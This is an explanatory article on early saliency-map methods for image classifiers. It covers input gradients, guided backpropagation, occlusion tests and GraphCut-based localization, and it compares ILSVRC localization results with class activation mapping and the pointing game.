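# Input gradients and guided backpropagation as early saliency methods for locating objects in images

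## What is a saliency map, and what does one need to know to read it?

A saliency map is a picture, the same size as an input image, that gives each pixel a value for its supposed importance to a model's output. In 2013 and 2014, researchers proposed two ways to make such maps for image classifiers, which are models that assign a photograph a label such as "dog". Both require little computation. One uses the gradient of the label's score with respect to the pixels. The other, guided backpropagation, alters that gradient as it passes back through the model and produces cleaner pictures.

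Both methods date from a time when image classifiers had suddenly become accurate, but researchers could explain little about why. A classifier in 2013 typically returned 1000 scores, one for each class of object it could recognize. If "dog" scored highest, the output didn't show where the dog was in the photograph or which pixels had raised the score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that without understanding why these models worked, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took on the narrower problem of ranking the pixels in one photograph by their influence on one class's score. They wanted to do this with a model trained only on image labels, without boxes or outlines marking where the objects were.

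The word "saliency" has an older use that causes some confusion. In vision science, a saliency map predicts where people will look in a picture, and researchers check it against recordings of eye movements. Making such a map doesn't require a classifier. Each map discussed here is computed from a particular trained model and can be bright where no person would look.

### ImageNet and its yearly challenge

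Researchers developed these classifiers around ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The challenge itself (ILSVRC) began in 2010 and ran every year on a subset of 1000 categories, with about 1.2 million training images. Each image has a single label, even if it shows both a strawberry and an apple, so the organizers let a program name five classes and counted it right if one of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matches.

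In 2012 a neural network cut that error to 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described its design in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and a year later the vast majority of entrants used networks of the same general kind.

ILSVRC also had a localization task, in which a program had to name the class of an object and draw a box around one instance of it. The box counted as correct if the area it shared with a hand-drawn box, divided by the area the two covered together, was more than 0.5. Hand-drawn boxes are expensive because drawing a tight box around a dog takes care and a second person to check it, whereas confirming that a picture contains a dog is a multiple-choice question. From 2012, only about 40% of the training images had boxes. This made weakly supervised localization appealing, which means finding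 where an object is with a model trained only on image labels.

### The parts of a convolutional network

A network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue. It passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output.

The early layers are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, then slides the filter along and repeats this. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford course, gives the example of a filter 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 colours deep (75 weights) that slides over an image 32 pixels square and produces a 28 by 28 grid of sums.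 This grid is called an activation map, and its values are high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layer often end up matching edges and contrasts of colour. Filters in deeper layers take activation maps as input instead of pixels, and tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters.

After a convolution comes a ReLU, a unit that passes positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero:

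$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

A ReLU is active when its input is positive. When its input is negative, it outputs zero, and a small change to that input doesn't affect later layers. Most of the later argument over guided backpropagation is about how to pass a signal backward through a ReLU.

Max-pooling shrinks an activation map by dividing it into small windows and keeping only the largest value in each. In an example from Li and colleagues, the top left window of a 4 by 4 grid holds two 1s, a 5 and a 6, so max-pooling keeps the 6. Doing the same for the other three windows leaves a 2 by 2 grid. The smaller grid no longer shows where each value was in its window, but a program can record the positions during pooling, and these records are called pooling switches.

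The last few layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before. The final layer puts out the class scores (also called logits), one per class. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by the formula

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. Suppose there are only three classes, and the scores are 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for boat. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. Now lower the cat score to −1 and leave the rest alone. The probability of "dog" climbs to 84%, though the dog score has not moved. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores to probabilities for this reason when they generated images typical of a class: a procedure that pushes up a probability can succeed merely by pushing down the competition.

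The 2012 winner had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, with max-pooling after the first, second and fifth convolutional layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues counted 60 million weights in it. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision until about 2020, when a different design, the transformer, began to displace them.

### Gradients, and how backpropagation finds them

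A derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes with one of its inputs. It is calculated by changing that input slightly and dividing the resulting change in output by the change in input. A function with many inputs has a derivative for each, and the full list is its gradient. The gradient of a class score with respect to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size at the time, has 150,528 entries.

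Nudging that many values one by one would take far too long. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives together using the chain rule, by which rates of change multiply along a chain. If the output moves 3 units for each unit of some middle quantity, and the middle quantity moves 2 for each unit of the input, the output moves 6 for each unit of the input. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, works through the function $f = (x + y) \cdot z$ with $x = -2$, $y = 5$ and $z = -4$. On the forward pass, the sum $q = x + y$ is 3 and $f$ is −12. The backward pass starts from $f$. Since $f = q \cdot z$, it changes by $z$, or −4, for each unit of $q$, and by $q$, or 3, for each unit of $z$. The sum $q$ changes one for one with $x$, so the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x$ is −4 × 1 = −4, and likewise for $y$. As a check, raising $x$ to −1.9 changes $f$ to −12.4, a fall of 0.4 for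 a nudge of 0.1.

Each step of the backward pass needs only the signal arriving from the output side and the local rate of change at that step. In a max-pooling window, the whole signal goes to the position that held the maximum. At a ReLU, the signal passes unchanged if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass and stops otherwise, regardless of the signal's own sign. Both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet (Zeiler and Fergus's method) replace this ReLU rule with another, so the signal that reaches the pixels is no longer the true gradient.

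Training a network and drawing a gradient map both use backpropagation, but they compute different derivatives. In training, backpropagation finds the derivative of a loss with respect to every weight. The loss is a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this over many images. To draw a gradient map, a researcher leaves the weights as they are and takes the derivative of one class score with respect to the pixels of one photograph. For a single product $w \cdot x$ of a weight and an input, the derivative with respect to $w$ is $x$, and the derivative with respect to $x$ is $w$. The pixel gradient is therefore built out of the network's weights, and the photograph affects it by determining which ReLUs are active and which positions win the pooling. The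 method takes little computation because one forward and one backward pass give all 150,528 values.

### Two precursors from 2009

Researchers were differentiating networks with respect to their input before 2013. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues did so to find out what a unit deep inside a network responds to. They held the weights fixed, started from an image of random pixels and repeatedly shifted the pixels in whatever direction raised the unit's activation, rescaling the image after each step to keep it within bounds. They tried this on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. Most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, since such a complicated function could easily have had many separate peaks. Simonyan and colleagues later applied the technique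 to the class scores of an ImageNet network. The resulting picture characterizes a unit or a class in general, but doesn't explain why a particular photograph received its label.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining each decision of a two-class classifier by the gradient of the predicted probability at that data point. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. They tested this on a classifier that separated handwritten twos from eights. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model that doesn't output probabilities, so they differentiated a smooth approximation that disagreed with it on 2% of the test digits. For some of the twos, the gradient marked the missing strokes that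 would have turned the digit into an eight.

Their chemical example makes a better case for explaining decisions one at a time. They trained a model to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. In most compounds that contained an epoxide, a group known to cause mutations, the gradient for epoxides was positive. In steroids it was just below zero, and chemists had established decades earlier that steroids are immune to the effect. A single ranking of features for the whole model would have hidden this difference.

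Baehrens and colleagues also identified a case where the method fails. When the probability is at a peak, the gradient is zero, even though changing some feature in either direction would lower the probability. The explanation therefore assigns no importance to a feature that is important.

### Covering part of the image

An occlusion test checks more directly whether a region matters, by covering part of the image and measuring how the class score or probability changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell steeply when the square hid the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball in view the top label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the model picks out the object rather than relying on its surroundings. Their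 three example photographs show that a classifier can depend on the object, but not how often it does. In one of the three, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to human faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog, so strong activity in a network does not prove that the activity matters to the class score.

Occlusion requires no calculus or access to the model's internals, but it does require a separate run of the network for every position of the square, so a 30 by 30 grid takes 900 runs. Krishna and Kamath (2026) raise a subtler problem in *Interpretability*, a University of Washington lecture. A photograph with a grey patch is unlike the pictures the model learned from, so some of the change in the output may come from the strangeness of the patch rather than the loss of what it covers.

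### Three questions for one map

People have used saliency maps to find where the object is, which pixels the model used, and what would change the score. A map that works for one of these purposes can be wrong for another.

An object's location depends only on the photograph, so a person can draw a box around the object and check the map against it. The pixels the model used depend on the model, and they may lie entirely outside the object. Krishna and Kamath describe a network trained on ImageNet whose saliency maps suggested that it recognized the class "carton" by watermarks on the photographs. Other researchers tested this by adding watermarks to unrelated pictures to see whether the predictions changed. For a network that relies on watermarks, a map that highlights one would be correct about the model but useless for finding the carton. A crisp outline of the carton would look much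 more convincing, but it would mislead the reader about what the model used. Krishna and Kamath call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it matches what the model is doing.

By definition, a gradient measures how small changes to the pixels would change the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 article, shows how far this can be from what the model used. Its example is a picture of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers, which the classifier correctly labels "rooster". The flowers are hardly the reason for the label, but a gradient map would mark them because repainting those pixels to restore the hidden parts of the bird would probably raise the score.

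The same difference between sensitivity and contribution appears in a two-variable function from a geoscience paper, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022). Take $Y = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point where both inputs are zero. The derivative with respect to $X_1$ is 1 and the derivative with respect to $X_2$ is 0, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. But $\sin(0) = 0$ and $\cos(0) = 1$, so the whole output comes from $X_2$. Both answers are correct, but they measure different quantities, with sensitivity in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output.

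The contributions in that function are easy to read off because the output is a sum with one term for each input. A class score cannot be split into one term per pixel, so anyone who wants to know which pixels a network used must first decide what the image would look like without them. An occlusion test, for example, replaces them with a grey square.

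## How is an input gradient turned into a saliency map?

Simonyan and colleagues began with a model much simpler than a convolutional network. Suppose the score of class $c$ were just a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

$$S_c(I) = w_c \cdot I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as a list of numbers, $w_c$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. Raising one pixel value by 1 changes the score by that pixel's weight, whatever the rest of the image contains. If three pixels have weights of 3, −5 and 0.1, changing the second pixel affects the score most, and changing the third hardly affects it. The size of each weight, ignoring its sign, therefore ranks the pixels by their influence on the class score.

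Sensitivity and contribution differ even in this simple model. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that weight times pixel value is a sensible measure of a pixel's contribution, since these products (with the bias) add up to the score. But if the program encodes black as 0, a map of these products can never mark a black ball on a white background. Simonyan and colleagues used the weights alone, so their maps measure sensitivity.

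### Treating a deep network as linear near one photograph

Near any one photograph, a deep network's class score behaves much like a weighted sum of the pixels, although it isn't one. We can find this sum with the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curved function near a chosen point with the straight line that touches it there. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has slope 6 at $x = 3$, so the line is $6x - 9$. The line is close to the true value at $x = 3.1$ (9.6 versus 9.61) but further off at $x = 5$ (21 versus 25).

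For a photograph $I_0$, the same approximation gives

$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The list $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels at $I_0$, and it plays the role that the weights had in the linear model. Unlike those weights, it has to be recomputed for every photograph, because different photographs activate different ReLUs. It also describes how the score changes only for images very close to $I_0$. Cutting the dog out of the photograph would be a much larger change, so we should not expect the linear approximation to hold.

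Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the largest entries of the gradient as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. To change the score by the same small amount, a pixel value with a derivative of 0.7 needs to change only a seventh as much as one with a derivative of 0.1.

### From derivatives to a picture

One forward pass and one backward pass produce three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue. A picture in shades of grey needs a single number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three:

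$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column and $k$ runs over the colour channels. Suppose a pixel's derivatives are 0.1 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.2 for blue. Their absolute values are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the pixel's saliency is 0.7. For a greyscale photograph there is only one derivative per pixel, and the absolute value is enough.

For each map in the paper, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the saliency maps of ten overlapping sub-images (the four corners, the centre, and the mirror image of each). They borrowed this step from Krizhevsky's network, which classified a photograph by averaging its predictions over ten such sub-images. Each published map took ten backward passes, although the method needs only one. They took absolute values before averaging, so derivatives of 0.7 in one sub-image and −0.7 in another average to 0.7 instead of cancelling.

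The absolute value discards the direction of the effect. In the example, adding green to the pixel would lower the class score, but a pixel with a green derivative of +0.7 would look identical in the map. The maximum discards which channel was strongest and the values of the other two. A pixel whose three derivatives are all 0.7 has the same saliency as the example pixel, 0.7, but brightening all three channels by one small unit would raise the score by 2.1 units for that pixel and lower it by 0.4 for the example pixel.

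Other ways of combining the channels keep more information. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, also tried the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. This gives about 0.73 for the example and 1.21 for the pixel with three equal derivatives, so it distinguishes the two pixels, but it still discards the signs of the derivatives.

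Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the images. Baehrens and colleagues kept it, which let them distinguish strokes to add to a handwritten digit from strokes to remove. Smilkov and colleagues observe that MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In photographs, an object can be lighter or darker than its background, so a white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet.

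Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared absolute and signed gradient values on networks they had retrained to give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern, such as a watermark, appeared in an image. They therefore knew that the pattern's pixels were responsible for that label. On all three image collections, gradient maps located the pattern better with absolute values than with signed ones. Taking the absolute value therefore seems a good way to find the pixels that matter in a photograph, though a poor way to learn what each pixel does.

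### The network and the published maps

Simonyan and colleagues used a network similar to Krizhevsky's, which won ILSVRC-2012, but with fewer filters. They trained it on the 1.2 million training images of ILSVRC-2013, blanking out random parts of the images for extra variation. On the validation images, its top-1 error, which counts only the highest-scoring class, was 39.7%. Its top-5 error was 17.7%, slightly better than the 18.2% of a single network of Krizhevsky's. The 16.4% from the 2012 challenge came from averaging several networks.

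"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" shows saliency maps for randomly selected test photographs, so the examples were not picked for how good they looked. Each map was computed for the class the network scored highest. Because the network's top-1 error was near 40%, that class would often have been wrong, and the map would then show which pixels the wrong class's score is most sensitive to.

The maps are mostly black, with grainy clusters of bright pixels. Most of the clusters lie on the object, but they rarely fill it or trace a clean outline. Smilkov and colleagues drew a gradient map for an image of a gazelle with a newer network, and judged that such maps only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. Samek and colleagues measured the graininess by saving maps as JPEG files, which are larger when a picture is noisy. On ImageNet photographs, their gradient maps averaged 22 kilobytes,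 compared with 18 for DeconvNet maps. The grain may come from the network's real behaviour or from using the gradient to measure it.

The map's appearance also depends on how derivatives are converted to brightness. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, so if the largest derivative sets the top of the brightness scale, the map can look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile, which makes the top 1% of pixels equally bright. Brightness in a gradient map is therefore best used to compare pixels within the same photograph.

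### Class score or probability?

In discussing their synthetic class images, which depict a class in general rather than a particular photograph, Simonyan and colleagues explained why they used the class score. They made these images with the technique of Erhan and colleagues, starting from a blank image and adding a penalty on large pixel values.

They avoided the probability there because a search could raise it merely by pushing down the rival scores, and when they tried it anyway, the results were less distinct. For the maps they simply used the class score again. The argument doesn't carry over as it stands, because drawing a map changes no pixels and there is no long search that could go astray. The derivatives do show a related effect, though. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of a softmax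 probability, which one can rearrange into

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c(1-P_c)\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1-P_c}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1, and the most likely rival classes get the largest weights. So the probability gradient is the gradient of the class's own score minus a weighted average of the gradients of its rivals' scores, with the difference multiplied by a common factor.

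This example uses the earlier network with three classes and scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for boat. The table lists four invented pixels and what each would contribute to a map for "dog".

| Pixel | Derivative of dog score | Derivative of cat score | Derivative of boat score | Derivative of dog probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.19 |
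| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.08 |

Simonyan and colleagues had reason to worry about pixels like D. The dog score doesn't depend on D at all, yet D would show up in a probability map for "dog", because changing it lowers the cat score. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, such pixels could well lie on the cat, so the class score is better for finding the dog.

Pixels A, B and C illustrate the case for using probabilities instead. All three are equally bright in a class-score map, but raising A increases every score by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Pixel B might be fur, so raising it increases the cat score nearly as much as the dog score. Only C has much effect on the difference between the two scores. Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *Why Not Other Classes?* that people who ask why a network chose a class usually want to know why it chose that class over the others, which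 the gradient of one score can't show. In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.73 for "northern fulmar" and 0.22 for the correct class. They used Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarser maps from gradients at a late layer, and found that the class-score maps for both species highlighted the bird. Each map is correct for its score, but the two maps do little to explain the mistake.

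A more basic objection to class scores is that adding the same function of the image to every score changes all their gradients but leaves every probability the same, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The practical drawback of probabilities is that the factor $P_c(1-P_c)$ is close to zero when the network is nearly certain. At a probability of 0.999, it is about 0.001. This shrinks every entry of the gradient equally, so it doesn't reorder the pixels within one map, but it makes maps of different photographs hard to compare. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods that suffer from this shrinkage.

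Experiments support using class-score and probability gradients for different purposes. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated a test by Wang and Wang on ImageNet validation photographs, shifting each pixel very slightly in the direction given by the sign of a gradient. Following the class-score gradient raised the class score, while following the contrastive gradient, which points the same way as the probability gradient, raised the probability and the share of photographs that the network classified correctly. Yang and colleagues, however, found planted patterns better with gradients of class scores than with gradients of probabilities, though the gap shrank as the number of classes grew. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated. The class score looks like the right choice for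 locating objects, as Simonyan and colleagues intended to do, though the reason they gave for choosing it was not about location.

### Are the sensitive pixels the object's pixels?

Simonyan and colleagues (2013) wrote in a single sentence, without a derivation, that "one can expect" the pixels with large derivatives to correspond to the location of the object. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) spelled out the underlying assumption that pixels that make up an object of the class contribute more to the class score than pixels that make up unrelated objects.

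That holds only if the network bases the score on the object. Training on image labels doesn't guarantee this, as the watermarks on the carton photographs suggest. Samek and colleagues warn that a "heatmap is not a segmentation mask" and give the example of a partly hidden bicycle, where the presence of a cyclist may be good evidence for "bicycle". They add that the evidence need not be in any one place, because statistics of the whole image can distinguish classes.

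Changes to pixels off the object must also have little effect on the score. Even a network that relies entirely on the object can violate this requirement. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly in the empty space on its left, where ink would close the loops. The score for "3" may be very sensitive to those pixels, although none of them belongs to the digit. The flowers in front of the rooster were a similar case. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a gradient shows what makes a picture more or less a car, not what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports large gradient values on stretches of plain sky in a photograph that a network correctly labelled "volcano".

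A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel value while all the others stay fixed, but an object occupies thousands of pixels that would appear or vanish together. Samek and colleagues tested whether the gradient's ranking of pixels still holds for larger changes. In 5040 photographs from each of three collections, they replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the patches that the gradient map ranked highest, and recorded how fast the score fell. They stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. On ImageNet photographs, the score fell faster in the gradient's order than in a random order, but on SUN397, a collection of scenes, it fell more slowly. The SUN397 classifier had been trained on a different set of photographs, and the researchers suspected that its gradients were unreliable on images unlike its training data. ImageNet photographs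 also tend to show a few objects without much clutter, which makes them a favourable case for the 2013 inference.

Finally, a saliency map covers the whole object only if the network's score is sensitive to every part of it. A network can recognize a dog from its face, and the score may then hardly respond to the legs and tail. Simonyan and colleagues noted that a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, so they used colour to extend the bright region to the rest.

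## How well did gradient maps locate objects?

Simonyan and colleagues tested their saliency maps by entering the localization task of ILSVRC-2013, which required a box around the object. The simplest way to get a box from a saliency map is to keep the pixels above some threshold and draw the tightest box around them. Simonyan and colleagues worried that only the most distinctive part of the object might be bright, so that the box would miss much of the rest.

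*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) later provided evidence that supports them. Its method searches for the smallest region of a photograph that must be blurred to make the class probability drop sharply. In 3558 photographs of animals from 76 classes, these regions marked the eyes more strongly than the feet, on average, in every class. A box around the face alone would usually be too small for the challenge.

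### From saliency map to box

The 2013 procedure had six steps, which the program repeated for each of the five classes that the network scored highest:

1. Compute the saliency map for the class.
2. Fit a foreground colour model to the pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency, meaning the brightest 5%.
3. Fit a background colour model to the pixels below the 30% quantile.
4. Label every pixel as foreground or background with GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm that Boykov and Jolly published in 2001.
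5. Keep only the largest connected component, which is the largest patch of touching foreground pixels.
6. Draw the tightest box around that patch.

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about 2500 pixels determine the model of the foreground colours and about 15,000 determine the model of the background colours. Neither model uses the other 65%. Each model is a Gaussian mixture, which describes a set of colours as a few overlapping clusters, each with its own centre and spread. A mixture can represent the colours of a dog that is partly brown and partly white, and it gives every possible colour a probability.

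GraphCut then looks for the labelling of the whole photograph with the lowest total cost. In a standard form, the cost is

$$E(L) = \sum_i -\log p(x_i \mid L_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,[L_i \neq L_j]$$

where $x_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ and $L_i$ is its label. The first sum charges each pixel for having a colour that is improbable under its label. The second runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels and charges $w_{ij}$ whenever the two labels differ. This charge is high if the two pixels have similar colours and low if there is a sharp change of colour between them, so the cheapest outlines tend to follow visible edges.

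Suppose a pixel's colour has a probability of 0.02 under the foreground model and 0.005 under the background model, which gives colour penalties of 3.9 and 5.3. Each of its four neighbours that has a different label adds 0.5. If all four neighbours are background, the total penalty is 3.9 + 2 = 5.9 for foreground and 5.3 for background. Background is lower, so the isolated pixel is removed from the foreground. If two of the neighbours are foreground, the totals are 4.9 for foreground and 6.3 for background, so the pixel joins the object.

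GraphCut treats the pixels as points joined by weighted links, adds one extra point for "foreground" and one for "background", and finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects the two extra points. Fast algorithms solve this problem exactly, without trying all $2^{50176}$ ways to label the 50,176 pixels as foreground or background.

A dog's leg can therefore end up inside the mask even if the saliency map is dark there, as long as it is connected to the face and has the same colours. This can go wrong when a brown dog lies on brown leaves, because the colour models then barely separate the dog from the ground.

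### The challenge result

An entry in the localization task could return five guesses per photograph, each with a class and a box. Russakovsky and colleagues counted a photograph as correct only if a single guess had both the right class and a box that passed the 0.5 overlap test. If a dog's true box is 200 pixels wide, a full-height box around the front 80 pixels has an overlap of 0.4 and fails, while one around the front 120 pixels has an overlap of 0.6 and passes. The organizers had discarded 3.5% of the photographs, such as those of heaps of bananas, because no one could reasonably box every instance.

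Simonyan and colleagues' entry had a top-5 localization error of 46.4% on the test set. The winner, a network described in *OverFeat* (2013) and trained on hand-drawn boxes, had an error of 29.9%. No other team entered the localization task that year. Simonyan and colleagues compared their result with their group's 2012 entry, which was fully supervised but had an error of 50.0% on the same data. That entry used older methods, with hand-designed image features and a detector that models an object as a set of movable parts.

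The localization error also counts every misclassified photograph, and the group's classification had improved a great deal in that year. The drop from 50.0% to 46.4% therefore doesn't by itself show that the saliency maps located objects better than the previous year's supervised boxes. The table separates classification from localization, using the classification errors that Russakovsky and colleagues list for each team. The last column divides the share of photographs with both class and box correct by the share with the class correct.

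| Entry | Trained on boxes | Top-5 classification error | Top-5 localization error | Correct boxes when the class was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2012 | Yes | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| Toronto (Krizhevsky's team), 2012 | Yes | 16.4% | 34.2% | 79% |
| Oxford, 2013 (gradient maps) | No | 15.2% | 46.4% | 63% |
| OverFeat, 2013 | Yes | 14.2% | 29.9% | 82% |

These percentages are rough, because a team's best classification entry may not have supplied the classes for its boxes. Using the 17.7% error of the single network in "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" changes the 63% to 65%. Either way, the 2013 entry seems to have beaten the 2012 one through better classification, despite slightly worse boxes. It is still impressive that a network trained without boxes came so close to a detector trained with them.

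### How much did the colour segmentation contribute?

The challenge result doesn't separate the map's contribution from GraphCut's. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) came closer to separating them by passing several kinds of map through the same segmentation algorithm. The test used 4276 ImageNet photographs in which people had marked the object's pixels. The photographs came from 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1000 that the networks had learned to classify.

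For each photograph, the researchers computed a map for the highest-scoring class and passed it to GrabCut. GrabCut extends GraphCut by refitting the colour models to the new foreground and background after each cut, then cutting again. They measured the result by intersection over union, as for boxes, but counted in pixels. Apart from the labelled photographs used to train the networks, they used only 98 segmented images, to check their design choices.

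The maps included the gradient, DeconvNet and DeSaliNet, a combination of the two that uses the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. The comparison also included a fixed Gaussian blob, which is the same for every photograph and uses no network. The table gives mean intersection over union for Krizhevsky's network (AlexNet) and VGG-16, a deeper network from Oxford.

| Map given to GrabCut | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
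|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| DeSaliNet | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| DeconvNet | 48.26 | 48.16 |
| Fixed blob (no network) | 46.27 | 46.27 |

An earlier method by Guillaumin and colleagues scored 57.3 on the same photographs, but it used boxes for 60,000 training images and outlines from another collection. The gradient scored almost as high with far less annotation.

DeSaliNet's maps were much crisper than the gradient's, but they did not produce better segmentations. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map, since a map that is bright only along an object's edges can leave holes in its interior. DeconvNet, whose maps also have clear edges, hardly improved on the blob, and it labelled fewer pixels correctly (75.85% with AlexNet, compared with 78.97% for the blob).

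GrabCut's masks scored 46.27 when it started from the blob, which contains no information about the particular photograph. Starting from the gradient instead raised the score by 10.8 points, to 57.07. The gradient therefore gives GrabCut some information about where the object is, but GrabCut would have achieved most of that score without it. The blob is also a good guess because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, so any test on such photographs should include a comparison of this kind.

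### Class activation mapping and the trouble with thresholds

In 2015, a different kind of map offered a way to locate objects without colour segmentation. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM). They removed a network's fully connected layers and instead summed each activation map of the last convolutional layer over all positions, then computed each class score as a weighted sum of these totals. If $A_k(p)$ is the value of activation map $k$ at position $p$ and $v_{ck}$ is its weight for class $c$, each position contributes $M_c(p)$ to the score:

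$$M_c(p) = \sum_k v_{ck}\,A_k(p), \qquad S_c = \sum_p M_c(p)$$

The values in the class activation map $M_c$ add up to the class score, so the map measures how much each position contributes to the score, whereas a gradient map measures sensitivity. However, these positions are in a late layer, and the map is coarse. In the best version it is 14 by 14 and is then enlarged to the size of the photograph.

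Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region with values above 20% of the map's maximum. On the ILSVRC validation photographs, class activation maps (CAM) from their modified GoogLeNet had a top-5 localization error of 43.0%, compared with 50.55% for gradient maps from the original GoogLeNet, a deep network that won the 2014 classification task. For VGG networks, the errors were 45.14% and 51.46%. For AlexNet, they were nearly equal, at 52.16% and 52.64%, but adding two convolutional layers lowered the CAM error to 49.53%.

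Some of this advantage came from changing the network. When Zhou and colleagues applied CAM to the original GoogLeNet, whose last maps are only 7 by 7, the error was 49.34%, barely better than the gradient's. They attributed the small improvement to the coarse grid.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, found the opposite ranking with the original GoogLeNet. They gave each method the correct class, so only the box could be wrong. They set the threshold at a multiple of each map's mean, choosing the best multiple for each method on separate photographs. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation (listed in their tables as an improved "Deconv") both had an error of 41.6%, compared with 48.1% for CAM.

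The choice of threshold rule can thus matter as much as the choice of map. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* reports box errors for three rules, each tuned separately for each map:

| Threshold rule | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the map's range | 46.0% | 50.2% |
| Fixed share of the map's total brightness | 43.9% | 47.0% |
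| Multiple of the map's mean | 41.7% | 42.0% |

The gradient is clearly better under the first rule, but the two are nearly equal under the third. Since the photographs and maps did not change, a difference of a few points between two methods in a localization table may be weak evidence about their maps.

### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues also devised a test, the pointing game, that avoids drawing boxes. A program computes a map for a class present in the photograph and finds the map's brightest pixel. The pixel counts as a hit if it lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. A map can score a hit if its brightest pixel is on a dog's nose, even if it doesn't cover the rest of the dog.

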